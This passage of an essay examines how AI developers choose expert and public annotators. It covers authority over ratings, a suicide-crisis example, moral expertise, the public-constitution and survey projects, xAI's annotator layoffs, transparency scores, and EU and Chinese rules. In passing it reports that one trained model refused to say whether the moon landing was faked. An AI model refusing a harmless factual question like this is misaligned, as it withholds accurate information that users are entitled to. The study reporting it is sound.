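Someone might object that annotators can't have authority over a developer that hires and instructs them. Coyne replies that governments set up agencies and then keep them at arm's length. The comparison works only if the developer gives up control over the panel's decisions. The panel is merely advisory if the developer can dismiss it after an unwelcome vote, whereas a minister who dislikes an agency's ruling may have to change the law to undo it.

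### Tone, dosage and elections

Coyne thinks the right role for annotators depends mainly on what would make an answer correct. Nothing makes an excited tone correct and a neutral one incorrect. Since the product belongs to the company, annotators can copy the company's taste, perhaps adding what they know about its customers. The right dose of a medicine, however, is a fact, and the developer's staff have no special knowledge of it, so they should treat pharmacists' judgements as evidence.

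His example of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He recommends authority in this case. There is a fact about who won, but he thinks that refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy, and that the public should have a binding say on them.

This example is less convincing than the other two. Joe Biden won, and if a representative panel voted that chatbots should not say so, the developer would have to withhold a well-established fact from people who asked. Coyne does say that those with authority need not have unlimited discretion, and accuracy is a good limit. A panel would be better suited to deciding whether a chatbot should argue for a position on abortion, where no expert can show which policy is correct.

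The pharmacist in the dosage example knows the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller, but pharmacology doesn't settle whether a chatbot should give that number to a teenager who has just said she wants to hurt herself. Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own annotators, instructions and checks. He thinks even "helpful" is too broad for a single question.

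### How projects mix up the roles

Coyne describes three ways a project can go wrong by confusing these roles, one of which he calls self-defeat. A developer would defeat its own purpose if it recruited parents to find out how the public feels about a blunt answer, then dropped those who disagreed with its staff, because it would be discarding the information it was looking for. Real cases are usually milder. OpenAI selected the InstructGPT annotators largely for agreement with its researchers, but also asked which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, as if they might know something the researchers didn't. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but also ran a chat channel where they could discuss hard cases with its staff. Coyne thinks this diluted their independent judgement, though perhaps unavoidably.

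Fragmentation happens when the instructions don't make clear whose standard to apply. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. One careful annotator could judge this by company policy, another by her own conscience, and a third by what she guessed the public would say. The developer would then be training on answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. A developer could test this by having several groups judge the same outputs under differently worded instructions.

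Coyne considers misattribution a particularly serious failure. It happens when a developer's public account of its annotators doesn't match what they did. Suppose a company announces that paediatricians decide what its model tells parents about fever, but its own staff wrote the rule on when to send a child to hospital and the paediatricians only checked whether answers followed it. If the rule is too lax and a child dies, people who remember the announcement will blame the paediatricians, who had no say in the rule. Coyne compares this with what Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering", in which someone escapes blame by making a decision appear to be somebody else's.

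Coyne does think a developer that honestly defers to experts shares some responsibility with them, since it had good reason not to interfere. But it's easy to exaggerate how much they share, because the developer still chose the experts, wrote the questions, combined the marks and released the product, while a doctor paid by the hour may never see the finished model. Coyne thinks one advantage of extension is that it leaves one party clearly answerable.

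### A reluctant user in a crisis

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been thinking about suicide. The chatbot suggests calling emergency services, and he refuses because the last time somebody called, police took him to hospital in handcuffs. In answer A, the chatbot presses him to call anyway. In answer B, it asks what would make the next few hours safer, and offers a crisis line and help contacting a friend. A psychiatrist marks A as better.

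Her mark combines several judgements. Some are factual: how likely he is to attempt suicide tonight, whether pressing him will lead to a call or make him close the chat, and what the emergency services in his area would do. Others are professional, such as what a competent clinician would ask before recommending an ambulance. She also has to judge how well that standard suits a chatbot, which can't examine him or check on him in the morning. Finally, she makes a moral judgement about how much danger justifies pressing a man to accept something he has refused.

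Psychiatrists could agree on all the facts and still choose different answers. Suppose they all put the chance of an attempt at 2%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that pressing him would prevent an attempt, and would do harm only if he wasn't going to make one. If a missed emergency is $k$ times as bad as an unnecessary call-out, pressing him is the better choice when his risk $p$ satisfies

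$$p \times k > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

A psychiatrist who thinks missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as pressing him needlessly would press him at any risk above 1%, so she chooses A. A colleague who thinks it is 24 times as bad would press him only above 4%, so he chooses B. Their training helps them estimate the 2% risk, and experience teaches them what a forced admission can do to a patient, which the man also knows from his own experience. But neither training nor experience can determine whether the ratio should be 99 or 24.

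If the developer followed Coyne's advice, it would ask about these things separately. Psychiatrists and researchers would estimate the risks, and clinicians would describe good practice. A representative group would choose the threshold, or the developer would choose it and say so. The developer could then see whether two psychiatrists disagree about the 2% or about the ratio, which it can't tell from their marks for A and B.

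The professional part is the hardest to separate. Clinical rules on when to override a patient's refusal already include a balance between liberty and safety that legislatures and courts helped set. If a developer asks clinicians only what good practice requires, their answer will include that moral choice, and the developer may record it as a medical finding.

The parts of an answer also affect one another. A kindly worded version of A might persuade the man where a brusque one would end the conversation, so somebody still has to judge the answer as a whole.

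One difficulty with a representative group is that few of its members would ever have been in the man's position. People who have been could give evidence to the group first, as witnesses do in court. Coyne similarly argues that, for evidence of harm, a wide range of experience matters more than proportional numbers, because outsiders may not anticipate how a decision will hurt someone.

Finally, someone has to decide how much each part of the work should count. Coyne admits that dividing the work doesn't settle this, and says the same three roles apply to that question too. They do, but that process has to end somewhere. Dividing annotation well can show where the psychiatrist is reporting what she knows and where she is choosing, but someone still has to make the final choice, and unless the developer has bound itself to a panel, that is the developer.

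### Are there experts on right and wrong?

If some people are experts on moral questions, the developer could treat the ratio as one more matter of evidence and ask them. In *Moral Experts*, a short article from 1972, Peter Singer argued that such experts exist. Prominent philosophers had held that their subject gave them no special standing to tell people what to do. Singer replied that moral philosophers are trained to spot bad arguments, they understand moral concepts, and they can spend their working days gathering facts and thinking about them. He concluded that they should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone with no training and little time.

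David Archard took the opposite view in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011), though he thinks the familiar argument for it, that philosophers disagree with one another, fails. He argues that modern moral philosophers anchor their theories in common-sense morality. If a theory implied that cruelty to children was fine, they would take that as a reason to reject it. But ordinary people already have a command of common-sense morality, so the philosophers are relying on a competence that everyone shares. Archard allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise in developing these judgements into a complete system, but he thinks they shouldn't want other people to defer to them, because autonomy and democracy are valuable.

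John-Stewart Gordon replied to Archard in 2014 with *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* An obvious objection to Archard is that people who share a starting point aren't equally good at working out what follows from it, just as few of the people who can count can prove a theorem about numbers. Common-sense morality also permitted slavery for centuries, and somebody had to argue against it. A defender of Archard could respond that enslaved people knew slavery was wrong without studying philosophy.

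In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. This is a problem for having ethicists compare pairs of answers, since one answer always comes first. It is less of a problem for Singer's case, which rests on careful argument rather than quick verdicts.

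If Singer is right, a developer should hire ethicists for the hard cases and give them the facts, plenty of time, and space to explain their answers. Asking them to pick the better of two answers would waste most of their expertise. The developer should also hire from several schools of thought, because a utilitarian and a follower of Kant may disagree about the reluctant man for equally careful reasons. If Archard is right, ethicists can still find contradictions in a rubric or work out what a rule implies in an unusual case, but the developer should give their preferences no more weight than anyone else's.

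The developer has to choose its ethicists, and there are no agreed answers to moral questions that it could use to test them. A manager will probably be most impressed by candidates whose conclusions he already finds sensible. The company would then be hiring ethicists to repeat its own opinions. Even if it found the wisest ethicists alive, Estlund could still ask why their wisdom gives them the right to decide.

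### For and against asking the public

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) argue that people need good reason to accept what an AI system does on morally controversial questions. The reason could be epistemic (the system is likely to be right) or political (its values came from a process that people who disagree should still respect). They examine crowdsourced moral judgements, RLHF and Constitutional AI, and conclude that none of them provides either kind of reason. This is a serious problem for a developer that relies on experts, because a pool of licensed doctors has no special claim to be right about the ratio and no mandate from the people affected.

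In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, André Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) ask whether letting the affected people decide democratically could justify a model's values politically. A developer can't justify those values by proving them correct, because moral philosophers haven't agreed on a theory, or even on how to choose between theories. However, Steingrüber and Baum doubt that democracy would be enough to prevent illegitimate coercion. They lean towards combining experts with public participation and adding safeguards against AI monopolies.

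In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2023) argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI uses a lot of resources, duplicates what democratic institutions already do, and is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would prefer to make the administrative side of government more democratic.

Laws on chatbots give his view some support. In 2025, for example, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Elected legislators are better placed to set such a duty than a developer relying on a survey, and people can vote them out. But a law like this leaves many details for someone at the company to decide, with or without asking the public, including how hard to press a user who has refused help.

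Public input also doesn't replace expertise. A representative panel would probably estimate the man's risk less accurately than psychiatrists, and its mandate wouldn't make the estimate any better. The case for public input is strongest for setting the threshold rather than estimating the risk.

### Two attempts to ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public write principles for a model. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, a training method based on a written list of principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such a list is easier for the public to understand and debate than crowdworkers' choices.

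*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't let the researchers balance the sample by race. The researchers also excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. That is understandable, although a model can affect people who have never heard of the technology.

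Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Some removals were matters of judgement. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything.

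To choose among the rest, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. They multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement, and kept statements that scored at least 0.723. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About four-fifths of all participants support it, but it fails because its score is only 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. The scoring therefore required much more than a bare majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

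The scoring method protected only minorities that the software had identified as a group. If a tenth of participants strongly oppose a statement but are spread evenly across both groups, and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, which is high enough for the statement to be included. People with a rare disability could easily be in that position.

The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics. The public's model explained why the moon landing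 was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

The paper's summary calls the models equally harmless, but the results section reports a small advantage for the model with Anthropic's constitution, just large enough to be statistically significant. The gap of 22 points on the Elo rating scale means raters would prefer that model about 53% of the time.

None of these tests measured whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The participants also had no say in what the model should do when two principles conflict. The researchers capped the list at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's constitution had 95. The participants influenced an experimental model but had no authority over Anthropic's products. Anthropic did later add a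 principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey that covered more countries but gave participants a narrower task. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers using the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

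The survey didn't ask people to read the Model Spec, so that figure doesn't mean that 80% of people approve of it. OpenAI also concedes that GPT-5 Thinking had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The model might therefore match people's taste even where the rules are vague. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

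OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went to internal review. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI did not adopt because of the risk of mass political targeting. Many wanted erotica for consenting adults too, which OpenAI put off until it had done more work on safeguards.

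In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the survey as evidence of people's preferences and kept the authority for itself. A good argument for doing so is that participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to think about millions of tailored political messages. But OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them, and it says that changes to its highest-level rules are less likely to be adopted. It lists legitimacy among the project's limitations because people may find the automated steps hard to interpret.

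In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published more of what participants had said. Participants ranked answers, rated criteria for a good answer, and could write their own criteria. The researchers released a cleaned set of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, along with a shorter set of up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full set rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for Islamic context. The shorter set contains neither and, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge, often reflects the dominant views among participants.

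In a follow-up study, scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking of two answers about 75% of the time, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time.

### Whose decisions people accept

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people accept decisions to remove Facebook posts or leave them up more readily when experts or ordinary users make them. They chose nine posts on which opinions were sharply divided and showed four of them to each of 93 American Facebook users. They assigned each post a decision at random, and attributed one of the four decisions to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about each decision, such as whether the process was fair and whether Facebook should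 keep using it. The answers added up to a score between 5 and 25.

Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries, which the researchers had expected to do best, and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. They scored 1.0 point higher than contractors, but chance could explain that difference. When participants compared the processes directly, 41% named experts the most trustworthy, while 51% named algorithms the most impartial.

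Agreement with the decision mattered more than who had made it. Each one-unit increase in agreement added about 1.9 points, slightly more than the gap between experts and algorithms. The posts were deliberately divisive, which may have made agreement unusually important. The sample was also small and better educated than the American public, and a Facebook post is very different from a conversation with a suicidal man. Still, a developer shouldn't count on an expert panel to win over people who think the panel got it wrong.

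Pan and colleagues distinguish perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept an authority, from moral legitimacy, which is whether the authority is justified. Perceived legitimacy is worth having because people cooperate more with institutions they accept. But for centuries most people accepted that men should rule over women, and their acceptance didn't make that rule justified. People can also reject a fair process because they lost. If approval depends heavily on agreeing with the outcome, a developer could raise approval by giving the majority whatever it wants, even at a minority's expense.

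The experiment gives another reason for caution. Participants thought better of a random decision when it was attributed to an expert panel, even though no panel had met and they knew almost nothing about who was supposed to be on it.

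## Who controls the choice of experts, and who can check it?

Before a paediatrician compares a model's answers, other people decide what the model is for, whether she qualifies as an expert, what the rubric rewards and how long she may spend. Afterwards, someone else decides whether to keep her judgement and how much weight to give it. She rarely meets any of these people, and outsiders usually can't find out who they were.

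### From the budget to the training run

The table shows who usually takes each decision when a developer works through a data vendor.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | What an expert can do if she disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should do, and how much to spend | The developer | Refuse the work, if she knows what it is for |
| Whom to recruit and remove | The vendor, to the developer's order | Complain to the vendor |
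| What the rubric rewards | A few experts and managers | Ask a team leader for a change |
| Whether a rating stands | A reviewer | Appeal, if the vendor allows it |
| How much each rating counts | The developer's engineers | Very little, because she doesn't see it happen |

The budget affects how carefully experts judge and whether the developer can see where they disagree, as well as how many ratings it gets. Suppose a developer has $60,000 for medical comparisons and pays doctors $150 an hour. That buys 400 hours, or 1,600 judgements at 15 minutes each. The developer can get one judgement on each of 1,600 pairs of answers, or three on each of about 530. If it chooses the larger set, it won't learn which pairs doctors disagree about. At five minutes each, the same money would buy 4,800 judgements, but the doctors might no longer have time to look up a guideline.

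Bianet describes Victoria (not her real name), a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task soon after she started. She lost her pay for any task that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks.

The experts who supply the material for a task don't always write its rubric. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about several of the workers in Dzieza's report, describes projects in which a team of lawyers, bankers or teachers acts out the work of a real office and produces a hundred or more documents for an invented company. A second team uses the documents to write problems that a model can't solve and rubrics for grading its attempts. A banker on the first team may never see the second team's criteria for good banking.

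An objection only has an effect if it reaches someone who can act on it. A preference comparison usually has no space for writing an objection. If the paediatrician thinks the rubric gives too few points for asking whether a child is drinking, she has to tell a team leader at the vendor. On Victoria's project, team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and some had written "No DMs!" on their profiles. Even a helpful team leader may only be able to pass the complaint on, because the developer controls the specification.

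The paediatrician could ignore the rule and give the rating she believes in. A reviewer may then correct it, or the engineers' software may classify her as unreliable and give her ratings less weight, as it probably would with the psychiatrist who gave nearly every answer a 2. Either way, her objection will appear in the data as a mistake. A simple remedy would be a second box on the form, where she could say that she has followed the rule but thinks it is wrong. The developer could then count and answer these objections.

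She can also leave, as Victoria did after a little over two months. When a vendor has plenty of applicants, one resignation won't change the rubric, and the developer may never hear the reason.

### How xAI replaced its generalists

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, employed many of its annotators directly and called them AI tutors. On 12 September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of them by email. Business Insider first reported the layoffs, and Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) and Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* also covered them. The annotation team was xAI's largest, and according to Business Insider the cuts removed about a third of it. The company told the tutors it would pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November.

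xAI's explanation was that it wanted specialists. The email said that the company had reviewed its work with human data, would expand its specialist tutors and no longer needed most of the general ones. In a post on X, it said specialists were adding a great deal of value and that it would increase their number tenfold, in fields including science, finance, medicine and safety.

In the days before the dismissals, Business Insider reported, managers told tutors to take tests that would help sort them by their strengths and interests. The tests covered subjects such as science, coding, finance and medicine, as well as Grok's personality and behaviour. One was for "shitposters and doomscrollers", meaning people who post deliberately silly or provocative things online and people who can't stop reading such posts.

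That last category makes sense for xAI, although no university or licensing board recognises it. xAI promotes Grok as irreverent and built it into a social network, so the company needs people who can tell whether a joke works there. The example shows how far a developer can define expertise by what its product needs. Neither the email nor the post explained how xAI had established that specialists' feedback improved Grok, or what would replace the generalists' judgements of tone and clarity. Specialists have a clear advantage on hard factual questions, so the change may have made Grok more accurate in medicine and finance. It could also have made Grok worse at explaining either subject to non-specialists.

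xAI's needs kept changing. In March 2026 it was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok about subjects such as distressed investing and mortgage-backed securities, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). It had also been looking for accountants, scientists and comedians. In June, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI had paused its hiring of specialists.

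Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, a Spanish version of the same report, cites people who knew about the decision. They said it was temporary and was made at least partly because the human resources department was overloaded and often couldn't process new candidates. They also said xAI had recruited financiers to make Grok attractive to Wall Street firms while its parent company, SpaceX, was preparing to go public. The head of training in medicine, law and science had left in April. xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions, so these reasons come only from unnamed sources.

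A few days later, xAI replaced Diego Pasini, the college-aged engineer who headed the whole team, with an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). An engineer can run such a team well, but he will have to rely more on tests and CVs if the specialist managers who could help him judge doctors and bankers leave.

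### What companies disclose

Developers release most major models with a system card, a document that describes how they built and tested the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, which says that the training data includes information that users or "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the 2025 card for the Claude 4 models, which mentions data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors". The Claude card adds that Anthropic works only with platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe working practices. These descriptions don't give the workers' qualifications, so a reader can't tell whether a psychiatrist or a philosophy student judged the answers about suicide.

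*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly assessment of how much AI companies disclose, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve of these cover how a company acquired its data, and three of the twelve concern people paid to produce it: who supplied the data, what instructions they received, and their pay, location and protections. OpenAI scored zero on all three. Its only point out of the twelve was for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

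| Company | Share of the twelve data-acquisition indicators met |
|---|---|
| IBM | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% |
| Writer | 58% |
| Google, Meta | 33% |
| Anthropic | 25% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 17% |
| OpenAI | 8% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% |

The highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues think the wide range of scores shows that secrecy is largely a company's choice. A hospital or law firm about to sign a large contract could therefore have a better chance than the public of finding out who trained a model.

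A company can score highly without revealing much about its annotators. It can earn the point on pay and conditions by stating that it doesn't know what they are. In the previous year, several companies gained points on labour by saying they used no human workers to create training data. None of the three indicators covers what qualifications the annotators had, who wrote the rubric or how often reviewers overruled the annotators.

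The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from stricter standards, since Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and introduced 55 new ones. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not, so the researchers compiled its report from public documents. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), had already listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers disclosed little.

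### What experts may know and say

Many annotators don't know whose model they are training, so journalists can't find out by asking them. On the projects that 凤凰网 describes, managers use code names and refer to the developer only as "the client". If workers identify the client, their contracts forbid them from telling anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets workers say only that they provide expertise in a certain field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models. Some workers are so afraid of being fired that they disguise even the code names when they discuss projects online, calling a project named Raven "Poe", for example.

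Developers have some good reasons for confidentiality. Competitors could learn from a list of unsolved problems what a model can't do, and an annotator who published the test questions could spoil them. Real conversations may also contain private details about users. These reasons justify keeping the material secret, but they don't explain why a psychiatrist isn't allowed to tell a colleague which company she is advising.

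Secrecy prevents experts from exercising ordinary professional judgement. A psychiatrist who doesn't know the client can't tell whether she has a conflict of interest, or refuse to help a company she distrusts. She can't judge whether an answer is safe for its users without knowing who they are. If the developer later announces that psychiatrists shaped its model, she may not realise that she was one of them. Even if she does, her contract may stop her from saying that she objected to the main rule.

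Courts can force the disclosure of some information, but the cases so far are mainly about how vendors treat workers, so judges have little reason to ask whether a vendor selected competent doctors. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, invasive monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing content. Surge AI faces claims that it stole wages and misclassified workers.

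### Paid by the company they judge

Nearly all experts who train commercial models are paid, directly or through a vendor, by the company whose product they judge. How much this matters depends on how the company uses their judgements. A developer that wants to improve its model benefits from harsh and accurate criticism, so it has no obvious reason to reward flattery. If it plans to publish the ratings as proof of safety, it benefits from high ones, and experts who hope for more work may know this.

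A conflict of interest can also tempt experts to mark a model down, for example if they expect it to take their jobs. An Emmy-winning documentary director told one of the workers in the 凤凰网 feature that he felt someone had handed him a shovel to dig his own grave. Doctors and lawyers also benefit financially when a chatbot tells users to consult one. That advice is often right, so it is hard to tell from a single rating whether the rater was being cautious or self-interested.

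In the United States, makers of drugs and medical devices must report most of their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports. This lets readers take the bias into account, though it doesn't remove it. The rule applies only to companies with certain medical products, so a doctor's fee for rating a general chatbot wouldn't normally be included.

The transparency index shows one way researchers can handle their own conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its leading authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state this on the first page, say they had finalised the scores before then, and name Rishi Bommasani as the colleague who reviewed Klyman's contributions. They also disclose that Bommasani helped write the European code of practice that the index discusses. A developer could publish a similar note about the psychiatrists behind a safety claim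 without revealing any of its technology.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates data labelling for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or prioritises emergency patients. Article 10 requires the companies that provide these systems to manage their data, including its annotation and labelling, in ways that suit the system's purpose. They must state what the data is supposed to measure and examine it for biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The technical documentation must describe the labelling procedures where relevant.

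Article 10 doesn't require annotators to have a particular qualification. The requirement to avoid errors is easier to apply to a wrong dose than to a disagreement among three psychiatrists about how a chatbot should respond. A provider might satisfy it by documenting the disagreement or by averaging the psychiatrists' judgements. The documentation is for regulators and official assessors, so neither patients nor the psychiatrists would normally see it.

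These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

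A chatbot that answers questions about fevers along with everything else is usually built on a general-purpose model, and the Act has separate rules for these models. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see, must explain how the developer obtained and selected its data. Developers who break these rules have been liable to penalties since 2 August 2026.

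Wan and colleagues conclude that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers, though they expect the summaries to reveal more about training data. The code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. A developer could truthfully report in its summary that it had bought human preference data without mentioning that 80% of the doctors worked in hospitals.

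### China's rules for annotators

China regulates the work of annotators more directly. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, companies that offer such services to the public must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules. They must also assess the quality of the labels, check samples for accuracy, and train and supervise annotators. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee adds that no one should both label and review data in the same task.

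Some of these duties would address complaints like Victoria's about unclear and shifting guidelines. But the same measures also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and annotators' training to strengthen their respect for the law. Clear labelling rules can therefore help the state control what a chatbot says about politics, as well as help doctors give consistent medical ratings.

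The government has also recognised "AI trainer" as an occupation since 2020. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security issued a national skill standard for it in 2021, with data annotators and algorithm testers as two branches. The standard has five levels, from 5 (junior worker) to 1 (senior technician). To pass, candidates must score at least 60 out of 100 in both a theory exam and a practical test. Candidates for the top two levels also need a broader review of their work.

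The standard's lowest level covers collecting, cleaning and labelling data, and basic operation of AI systems. People at level 4 also define categories and check other people's labels. Work from level 3 upwards includes writing rules for processing data, testing algorithms, designing systems and training colleagues.

This credential certifies skill at annotation, whereas a medical licence certifies knowledge of medicine, and a person may have one without the other. A project that needs both could have a level 1 trainer design the process and a paediatrician supply the medical judgement. If a vendor advertised "certified experts" without naming the certificate, its customers would not know which kind of expertise they were getting.

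### What the professions do

Medical and legal bodies have concentrated on doctors and lawyers who use AI with their own patients and clients. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) explains how lawyers' existing duties, such as competence and confidentiality, apply when they use generative AI. That year, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American authorities that license doctors, advised that doctors remain responsible when they rely on an AI tool. Neither document is about selecting doctors or lawyers to train a model.

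Professional duties still apply to some annotation work. A lawyer who bases a test question on an old case must not reveal a client's secrets, even if the vendor asks for realistic detail. Vendors can also use licensing boards' registers to confirm that a doctor's licence is valid.

Professional bodies could do more, for example by nominating rubric authors or publishing advice on which specialists suit which tasks. They would be harder for a developer to dismiss than individual contractors, and they could pass on an objection without revealing which doctor made it. But they represent their members' interests, and an association of family doctors might favour rules that send more parents to family doctors.

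### A record for one set of ratings

Much of the information outsiders need to check the choice of experts would fit on one page. Here is an invented example of such a record, for ratings in which psychiatrists marked a chatbot's answers to suicidal users as acceptable or unacceptable.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To train a reward model, not to show that the chatbot is safe |
| Pool | 24 psychiatrists completed the work, out of 90 applicants |
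| Criteria | A licence checked against a public register, two years' work with suicidal patients, and 70% on test cases written by the developer's staff |
| Exclusions | 31 lacked the licence or experience, 25 failed the test and 8 withdrew. The vendor removed 2 during the work for disagreeing with reference labels, and discarded their ratings |
| Country of practice | United States 18, elsewhere 6 |
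| Pay | $150 an hour, including the test, with 10 minutes allowed per answer |
| Other interests | 3 psychiatrists also do other paid work for the developer |
| Rubric authors | Two of the developer's employees and one psychiatrist employed by the vendor. Five people who have had suicidal thoughts commented on a draft |
| Objections | 7 psychiatrists opposed the rule on when to suggest emergency services, and the developer kept it |
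| Agreement | 1,200 answers with three ratings each: 900 unanimous and 300 split two to one. 83% of pairs agreed (kappa 0.60, with chance agreement of 58%) |
| Overrulings | The developer's reviewer examined the 300 split verdicts and reversed 90, of which 81 went from unacceptable to acceptable |
| Weighting | All 1,200 final verdicts count equally |

The line on overrulings deserves the most attention. Suppose the majority had called 180 of the split answers unacceptable and 120 acceptable. The reviewer then reversed 45% of the unfavourable verdicts (81 of 180) but only 7.5% of the favourable ones (9 of 120). The psychiatrists may have misread the rule and been too strict, or the reviewer, who works for the developer, may have been too lenient. Readers can't tell which from the record, but they can see that somebody should examine those 81 answers. If a company published only the kappa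 of 0.60, readers couldn't see the problem.

The two removals also need checking, because those psychiatrists may have missed obvious dangers or may have been applying a different but defensible standard.

Publishing a record like this would carry some risk for the psychiatrists. If only one of them practises in a small country, naming the country could identify her, so the invented record groups six people under "elsewhere". People who rate answers about suicide or abortion may face harassment if their names become public. Most readers don't need names if someone independent has checked that the licences are real.

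Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold the answers and the full rubric than to withhold the figures in the table. A competitor could learn a little from the pay rate and might try to hire the same people, but it couldn't rebuild the training data from a count of split verdicts. If a contract forbids disclosure, the developer can say so, and a company that explains this clearly generally gets credit in the transparency index.

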